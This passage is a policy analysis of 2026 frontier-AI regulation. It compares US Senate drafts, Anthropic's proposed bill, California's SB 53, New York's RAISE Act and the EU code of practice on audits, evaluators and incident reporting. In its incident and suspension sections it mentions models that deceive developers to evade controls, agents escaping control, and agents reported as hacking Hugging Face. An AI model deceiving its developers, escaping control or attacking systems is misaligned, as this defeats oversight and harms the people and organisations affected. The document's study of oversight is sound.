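Reasonable precautions would be hard to judge because nobody yet agrees on what they are for a frontier model. A court can compare a surgeon with other competent surgeons, but only a handful of companies build these models, and they could all be careless in the same way. Much would also depend on how much access the government auditors had. If the secretary could only request proof, the company would choose which documents to send, and the arrangement would be little more than confidential reporting on demand. Auditors with access to staff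 and test records could check whether the documents left out anything important. The reports do not specify how much auditors could see, whether they could examine models in internal use, or what would prompt the secretary to act.

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it could have replaced the annual audits in Illinois with an examination held only when the secretary wanted one.

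### The quarrel with Anthropic

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold, according to a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, relayed by Newsquawk (2026). In this dispute, which dates from July, Anthropic reportedly wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and opposed giving the government a standing power to obtain injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. Officials could use such a power whenever they judged it necessary, without new legislation for each emergency.

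So the company was apparently asking for more disclosure and less government power than the senators had in mind. These positions fit together. Anthropic already publishes long reports on its models, and a disclosure law would require its competitors to do the same. Government power had also recently been used against the company. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that in June Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Any link between those events and its position in July is a guess, but they gave the company good reason to care about who can order a shutdown and on what grounds.

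Anthropic supported some form of binding law. In June it had published a framework under which developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, protect their model weights and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review the findings. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would be tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time to go "beyond transparency" to more serious regulation.

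### The October bill was Anthropic's

In mid-October, news outlets reported on a draft bill written by Anthropic, separate from the senators' draft, that included registered evaluators and court-ordered shutdowns. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported the company's confirmation on 16 October that it was circulating the draft in Congress. The reports named no senator or representative as its sponsor. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the company's framework from earlier in the year.

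Reuters summarised details of the draft that Politico had seen first. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess both the company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. On that wording, an evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment would not have to report it until the assessment ended, although nothing in the reports suggests that the draft would forbid an earlier warning.

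Commerce could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. If that clause had been law in June, the government would have needed a judge's approval for a suspension like the one it imposed on Anthropic.

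The numbers match California's definition of catastrophic risk. In California they determine which dangers a company has to plan for, so a remote danger can count. In Anthropic's draft they are part of the test for stopping a model, and the danger must also be imminent. The biology model might well not be stopped under that test. It could give expert help with a weapon, but a judge might find no imminent risk until there was evidence that somebody was trying to build one. By then, if the developer had released the weights, copies of the model could be on thousands of computers. A lower standard would make it easier to act in time, but it would also make it easier for an administration to shut down a company it disliked, which is a reasonable worry after the events of 2026.

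Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House. Like the senators' draft, Anthropic's would override some state laws, including California's. The company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position depends on whether this draft counts as strong.

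| | S. 2938 (2025) | Senators' draft (2026), as reported | Anthropic's draft (October 2026), as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | Energy Department testers, with outside assessors where feasible | The commerce secretary, who could demand proof and send government auditors | Independent evaluators who register with Commerce |
| What could keep a model off the market | The developer's refusal to participate | Federal action against an unsafe model, with a role for the courts | A judge's order, on grounds of imminent risk |
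| Effect on state AI laws | No preemption clause | Overrides them | Overrides certain laws, including California's |
| Sponsors | Hawley and Blumenthal | Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | None named |

### Government testers or independent auditors

In a letter of 16 September, a coalition called for mandatory independent audits, which neither S. 2938 nor the reported Senate draft would have required. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". Her point supports outside scrutiny in general, but it doesn't settle whether the outside evaluators should work for the government.

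Government testers can draw on classified knowledge that private auditors can't easily get. If a model offers advice on designing a nuclear weapon, the people who can judge that advice work with secret designs, many of them in laboratories that the Energy Department oversees. A private auditor without clearance could establish that the model had answered the question but not that the answer would work. Classified knowledge also helps in testing for some cyberattacks. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign military is exploiting a flaw that the software's maker has not found, and it can check whether the model finds that flaw too. Government testers also don't depend on the developer for business.

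But secrecy can leave even senators unsure who is in charge of testing, which gives the public little chance of judging whether the testing is any good. This happened in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, and his administration built a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems around it but did not make the framework public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates urged Trump to release it. Senators had already asked the administration, in Senator Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which agencies and officials were responsible for evaluating models and deciding on their release. They listed seven bodies that might be involved, from the National Security Agency to the White House science office, and asked about opportunities for independent experts.

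Government testers also answer to politicians. The administration that would have run the tests had banned Anthropic, one of the leading developers, from the Pentagon. Outsiders would have struggled to distinguish an unfavourable result for Anthropic, based on secret evidence, from a reprisal. A favourable result for a company on good terms with the White House would have raised suspicions of favouritism. Private auditors also have conflicts of interest, usually financial, but a law can at least require several of them to compete and a public body to supervise them.

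Government testers and company auditors cannot replace each other. S. 2938 provides for testing models but does almost nothing about auditing the companies that build them. Its "classified, independent third-party assessments" could have brought in private experts with security clearances, but they too would have been testing models. Mandatory audits without government testers would also leave a gap, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests for nuclear or biological risks properly without knowing whether they were the right tests to run.

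### Trump's opposition and the White House accord

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. He dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces" and encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

The talks began September with promise but stalled in less than three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". Cruz and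 Klobuchar confirmed at the end of the month that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz, who said he was frustrated, told Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any markup (the committee session in which members amend a bill and vote on it) would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI at the White House. The company heads were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to AP, the accord's measures included having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord also left open the possibility of future regulation.

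The auditor clause is a partial concession. Six of the most powerful companies in the industry, and a president who opposes regulation, accepted in principle that outsiders should examine safety, but they did not agree to make this compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that dismisses its auditor, or lets the auditor see only part of its work, may embarrass itself but breaks no audit law. The accord therefore offers the least assurance about the company with the most to hide, because that company can stop cooperating.

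### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Thune will therefore stop being majority leader in January 2027, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. They held these posts throughout the negotiation but did not manage to introduce the draft, and they do not appear to have introduced it by early December. A bill introduced that late would have lapsed within weeks.

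Cruz still hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, a November AP story published by WFTV. Klobuchar will be in the majority, so a version of the draft could return. But it would compete with proposals from Democrats, who will no longer need Republican approval to hold hearings.

Senator Maria Cantwell is the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee and so the most likely person to chair it. In October she announced a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. It would require developers to report serious safety and security incidents promptly. A briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists examples including AI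 agents escaping their developer's control, models with dangerous hacking abilities, the breakdown of an important safeguard, and unsafe "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design more capable ones. California does not require an incident report for an alarming test result alone. If Cantwell's framework requires developers to report a dangerous capability in itself, they might have to tell the government about such a result before anyone is hurt.

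Government testing also has a new advocate in Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee. He has proposed a process for testing and verifying models under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Hickenlooper, who co-sponsored S. 3312 when it relied on self-certification, now lists "robust third-party evaluation requirements" among his priorities. Hickenlooper has also proposed a select committee on AI, which Cruz said "makes no sense". Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not taken a position on a new committee. If the Senate created one, committee chairs who have their own AI bills would lose influence over them.

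With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which seems possible on catastrophic risk, given Cruz's remarks. Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, can veto whatever passes. To override him, Democrats voting together would need about 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring expected openings for bipartisan legislation but called the scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Purser was more hopeful than she had been a year earlier, partly because states had begun "aggressively passing laws" and Congress was feeling the pressure.

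## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: publication and incident reports

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the first American state law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Both laws require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Lawmakers in both states considered requiring audits but left them out.

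### Which developers are covered

SB 53 reserves most of its duties for large frontier developers, those above the $500 million revenue threshold. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a copy of the enacted text, a smaller frontier developer releasing a model has to publish only the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company, and need not mention any dangers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and may not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the act sets no fine if a smaller one breaks these rules.

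A company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the state's expert group, advised against thresholds based on company size and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made the same argument against the bill in a letter reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators kept the revenue test to spare smaller companies, though they acknowledged in the act that those companies might need regulating later. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General make them directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

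New York also adopted the revenue test. The original RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had almost no revenue could have met those thresholds, but it would not have the additional duties that the amended act places on large developers.

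### The framework and the release report

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

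The company must follow its framework but may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under that wording, a company could weaken its framework, release a model the next day, and publicly explain the change four weeks later.

Developers may include the transparency report due at a model's release in its system card, the long document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

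### Outside evaluation is optional

SB 53 does not require developers to let anyone else test their models. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and the release report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required much more. According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Bennett, 2025), developers would have had to publish details of outside assessments, including the results, how much time and access the assessors had before release, whether the assessors were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public or officials. The enacted law requires none of these details. In the biology example, the company could report that outside biologists had taken part without mentioning that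 they had only two days and never saw the model with its filters off, unless that omission made the report materially misleading.

The act's definition of deployment helps outside evaluators. It excludes giving them a model to test, so a company can give them early access without having to publish its release report. But if the company's framework promises outside testing, the company can be fined for skipping it, so a cautious lawyer might advise against making the promise.

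### What counts as an incident

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

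The July draft covered any unauthorised access to the weights. Under the enacted law, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the company would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt. The draft analysis also describes an amendment, absent from the final law, that would have required a company to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed certain of its own capability thresholds. This could have alerted the state to the biology result before release.

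The definition also fits some newer dangers badly, such as attacks on computers rather than people. OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack in 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face. If an attack like this injures nobody and does not amount to a catastrophe, the developer has to report it only if the agents also deceived the developer in the way the act describes.

Besides the 15-day report to California's Office of Emergency Services, a developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review those reports. The trade groups complained that a company might not know all the facts after 15 days, but the act allows it to amend its report later.

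New York keeps the 72-hour deadline of its original bill. Reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The short deadline is more useful to an agency that wants to warn others about an attack still under way, but a first report made that quickly will often be incomplete. If someone else has modified the model, the developer may explain what it does not know, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

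### Employees who raise concerns

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who is punished and sues must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

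Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and they must share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter, withholding each report from any director or officer accused in it.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong for members of a safety team, who have better protection than most workers. But an engineer on another team who notices an altered test result has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Contractors also lost the special protection, which leaves out red-teamers and auditors, according to the committee's September analysis. These outsiders are the most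 likely to see where a company's published report differs from its tests.

The trade groups argued that California's existing law was strong enough and that a concept like "substantial danger" was too subjective for research, where colleagues often disagree about risk. New York seems to have accepted a similar position, since MultiState reports that the final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

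### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer in California may redact its published documents for reasons that include public safety, trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The developer must keep the originals, but SB 53 gives no official a specific right to see them. The state would have to use its general powers of investigation or obtain the documents in a lawsuit. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies.

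If the Attorney General suspects that a large developer has lied about its risks, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the company can argue that its statement was honest and reasonable. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The act does not specify whether a false sentence repeated in five documents counts as one violation or five. It also does not provide for a court order to correct the statement or withdraw the model, although SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek injunctions.

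The trade groups considered even this excessive. They objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before being fined. The July draft had allowed 30 days for minor, unknowing violations. The final act has no such grace period, but it requires the penalty to reflect the severity of the violation.

New York cut its penalties further. The legislature's original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, puts the new cap at $1 million per violation.

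New York's regulator may nevertheless be stronger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad powers for the Department of Financial Services to make and enforce rules, and large developers will help pay for the oversight. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has little power to write rules, and it depends on the Attorney General to sue. If frameworks are vague, New York's regulator might be able to demand more detail without a new law.

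| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Thresholds for the fullest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Published documents | Safety framework and release report | Safety plan and transparency report |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours |
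| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Special protection for employees | Yes, for those who work on safety risks | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

### How the audit clauses came and went

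California's legislature first approved an audit requirement in 2024. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026 to check whether they complied with the bill. A new state board would have overseen the scheme and set standards for the audits.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict rules to even a large model's most basic functions. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence of what AI systems could do. None of these objections was about auditors. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

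He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead an expert group. Its June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The group argued that disclosure could reveal only what developers knew, and that outside evaluators could find risks developers had missed, partly because they were more numerous, had more varied backgrounds and had no commercial ties to the company.

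Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on that report. In July 2025, he agreed to add annual audits starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. Developers would have had to give the auditor all the information needed for the audit and send the Attorney General a summary of the result. Auditors who broke the rules would also have faced penalties.

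Explaining the committee's reasons, Bennett compared letting companies audit themselves to letting students grade their own exams, and said that waiting for a catastrophe before requiring audits would help only bad actors. He also argued that government should help create a market for AI auditors when economic forces do not support one. The main argument against the clause was practical. Commenters on a draft of the expert group's report had warned that there were few qualified evaluators, no settled standards, and obstacles to accessing the models, which is why the audit requirement was delayed until 2030.

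The audit clause had been removed by the September hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed its removal first among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which concerns applied to audits. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement that companies publish their assessments of risk from internal use. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that the bill was weakened because of lobbying by the technology industry.

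It is harder to tell when New York dropped its audit clause. Early drafts of RAISE contained one, and Bennett wrote in July 2025 that the version the legislature had just passed required audits. But his September comparison of the two bills did not mention audits, although they would by then have been an obvious difference from SB 53. The clause may therefore have been removed before the legislature voted in June. Hochul said she rewrote the bill because it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, which is not an objection to audits in particular.

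Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). They returned in part under Newsom, who signed two laws on AI auditors that September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

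### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

The public can see only part of how SB 53 is working, because the act exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from California's public records law. Outsiders can't count the incident reports until the Office of Emergency Services produces its first yearly summary, which is due in 2027 and must not name companies. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports.

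Published frameworks are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that the law has changed anything. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. Better evidence would be a company that published little before 2026 and then published more, or one that wanted to publish less but couldn't because of the law.

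The Attorney General has to go to court to collect a penalty, so a fine would become public, though a warning letter might not. In February, when the law had been in force for just over a month, Wiener considered it too early to judge. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), still described California as being at the beginning of implementation. The state had yet to settle questions such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report's summary mentions no fines or lawsuits, but it warns that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

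Ziosi and colleagues know the subject well but are not entirely independent of it. One of them, Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group behind the law and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Their call for better incident reporting is more persuasive because they favour the general approach.

### Is disclosure enough?

The simplest argument for requiring disclosure without audits is that it costs little. Leading companies already write most of these documents, and the state doesn't need a large staff of engineers or enough qualified auditors to check them. The law also prevents a company from gaining an advantage by no longer publishing them. Anthropic warned that, without SB 53, competition could push developers to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes.

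Publication also lets many people look for mistakes. A biologist can point out that a test was too easy, and a rival can ask why its own model failed a similar one. California's expert group cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. If those companies had been required to publish their research, the public might have learned of the danger much earlier.

The third argument is about timing. If a legislature wrote today's best biology test into law, companies might still be running it years after it had stopped measuring anything useful. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, therefore calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a fast-changing technology. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) also see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence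 that legislators could use to write better rules later.

This last argument is the strongest of the three, but it works better against detailed technical standards than against audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described even if the legislature didn't choose those tests. The evidence SB 53 generates is also less useful if nobody checks it. Differences between ten companies' summaries may reflect how candid the companies are or how well they write more than how safe their models are. According to the committee's September analysis, uneven detail in existing model reports can similarly give the false impression that some models are safer than others.

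SB 53 can penalise a company for making specific commitments, although customers and journalists may reward it for them. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every model for at least four weeks, while another promises "appropriate testing, with external input where useful". If the first allows only three weeks because of a launch date, it has broken the law. The second could allow three days and probably still comply with its framework. Its report might also read better, because it would have no missed commitment to explain.

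An audit that checked only compliance would have the same weakness. The 2030 audit in the July draft would also have assessed whether the company's protocol was clear enough to support a meaningful conclusion, so the second company could have received a bad report for vagueness. Under the enacted law, the state would have to argue in court that a vague framework did not meet the act's requirements. Anthropic supported SB 53 without an audit requirement in 2025, but by June 2026 it wanted federal law to require an independent evaluator as well.

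## The European Union's AI Act: reports to a regulator and outside evaluation

Anthropic had already accepted an independent evaluator requirement in Europe when it asked Congress for one in June 2026. It had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test their most advanced models, with two exceptions. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate these models itself, fine their developers and require them to withdraw a model from the market.

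### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which means risk specific to the most advanced capabilities and large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's examples include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Unlike California, the EU does not define the danger by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

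*EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, describes two ways a model can enter this group. The act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs in it. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer, though models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic.

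The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue test. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In an accompanying statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

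The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the central provision, lists four duties. The company must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
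- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The article sets no deadline in days for incident reports, whereas California and New York do. It also doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a company could read the duty to evaluate as one its own staff can fulfil. The requirement to bring in outsiders comes from the code.

The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers models that a company never sells. The Commission, however, interprets signatories' commitments under the code broadly. In April 2026, when Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not available in the EU, a Commission spokesman said that the code still obliged the company to assess and reduce risks from a service that might never be offered there (RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU,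 including on its cyber security models, Commission says*).

### What goes into the framework and the model report

The code requires a safety framework, as California does, but is more specific about the contents. A signatory must set out its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, divide each risk into tiers, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also state who in the company is responsible for what, and disclose whether anyone outside the company, including a government, has input into decisions to proceed with a model.

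In the framework, the company must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, a developer whose best model gives a novice limited help with a biological weapon would have to estimate when a later model might give expert help. The estimate can be a range of dates and may well be wrong, but it gives officials some notice, which no American law discussed so far provides.

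The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the EU market. The framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", whereas California only requires developers to describe their approach. The EU requirement sets a minimum standard, but a loose one, because the practices of a few companies mostly determine the state of the art.

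Signatories run light tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose in advance, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. Before release they must carry out a full assessment, in which they identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The decision to develop, release or use the model must follow from that judgement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The company must also specify which attackers its security is meant to keep out, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), so a company that plans only for ordinary criminals would have to state that in writing.

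In the model report, the company explains to the AI Office how it did all this for a particular model. In the biology example, the company would have to account for the answers that worried the biologists and its conclusion that the filters made the risk acceptable. The company would find it harder to leave the result out than under California's law, because the AI Office can ask for the underlying documents.

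The public learns less than the regulator does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where needed to deal with systemic risks, and models similar to ones already judged safe are exempt (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). The Commission must keep what it receives confidential. In California, companies publish their documents and may redact them, while in the EU they report privately to a regulator. Because the same companies sell in both places, Europeans can often read in Californian documents what the AI Office keeps confidential.

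### When outside evaluators must test a model

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires signatories to ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The evaluators must have relevant academic or professional technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

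The evaluators must also get adequate access. The summary's examples include the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), technical data on its internal calculations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. With that version, evaluators in the biology case could ask the dangerous questions and read the answers themselves.

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe" to another that has already gone through the process. The company must show this, partly through comparable benchmark scores, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This makes sense for minor updates, which companies release every few weeks. It is riskier when the benchmarks miss an important change. For example, two models could score the same on a biology exam even though only one of them can work unsupervised for a week.

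A company is also excused if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. Qualified evaluators are so few that some companies will fail to find one despite trying in good faith. But a company can also end up without one because it began looking a month before launch or offered terms that no careful evaluator would accept. The Commission would then have to judge whether the company's efforts were reasonable, probably after the model was on sale.

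Even where neither exception applies, the outsiders evaluate the model but do not audit the company's records or conduct. (A different EU law requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms.) The AI Office does not run the evaluation either, though an early draft of the code named it among the bodies that might test a model before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Officials must now use their separate powers under the act to test a model themselves.

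### Who signed, and what the others must show

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from the European Commission. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the external-evaluation rule. Outlook Business (2025) reported that the company considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful.

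Meta refused to sign any part of the code, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed it either. All four must still obey the act if they put models on the EU market. Under Article 55, if the developer of a model with systemic risk follows neither the code nor an official European standard, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

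So Meta can propose another way of testing its models, perhaps without outside evaluators. It would have to persuade officials that its in-house tests were adequate, and they would compare those tests with what its competitors do. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust and other companies should expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These advantages make the code less voluntary than it looks, though a large company can still choose not to sign and to handle the extra requests.

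### What the Commission can do

The Commission's mildest formal power is to demand documents and information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask for the records that the act requires and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline.

European Commission officials can go further and evaluate the model. *Article 92* allows this when they have too little information to judge compliance, or when they want to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. They can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. They can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, who must be independent of every AI provider under *Article 68*. Under the code, the developer brings in the outside evaluator instead.

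Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer for new safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The drafting is odd because the clause on making companies comply refers to the articles on documentation and EU representatives but leaves out Article 55. Under a literal reading, the Commission needs a worrying evaluation before it can request a safeguard, but it can request a recall whenever it finds one "necessary and appropriate". A developer facing a recall would surely argue that legislators did not intend this.

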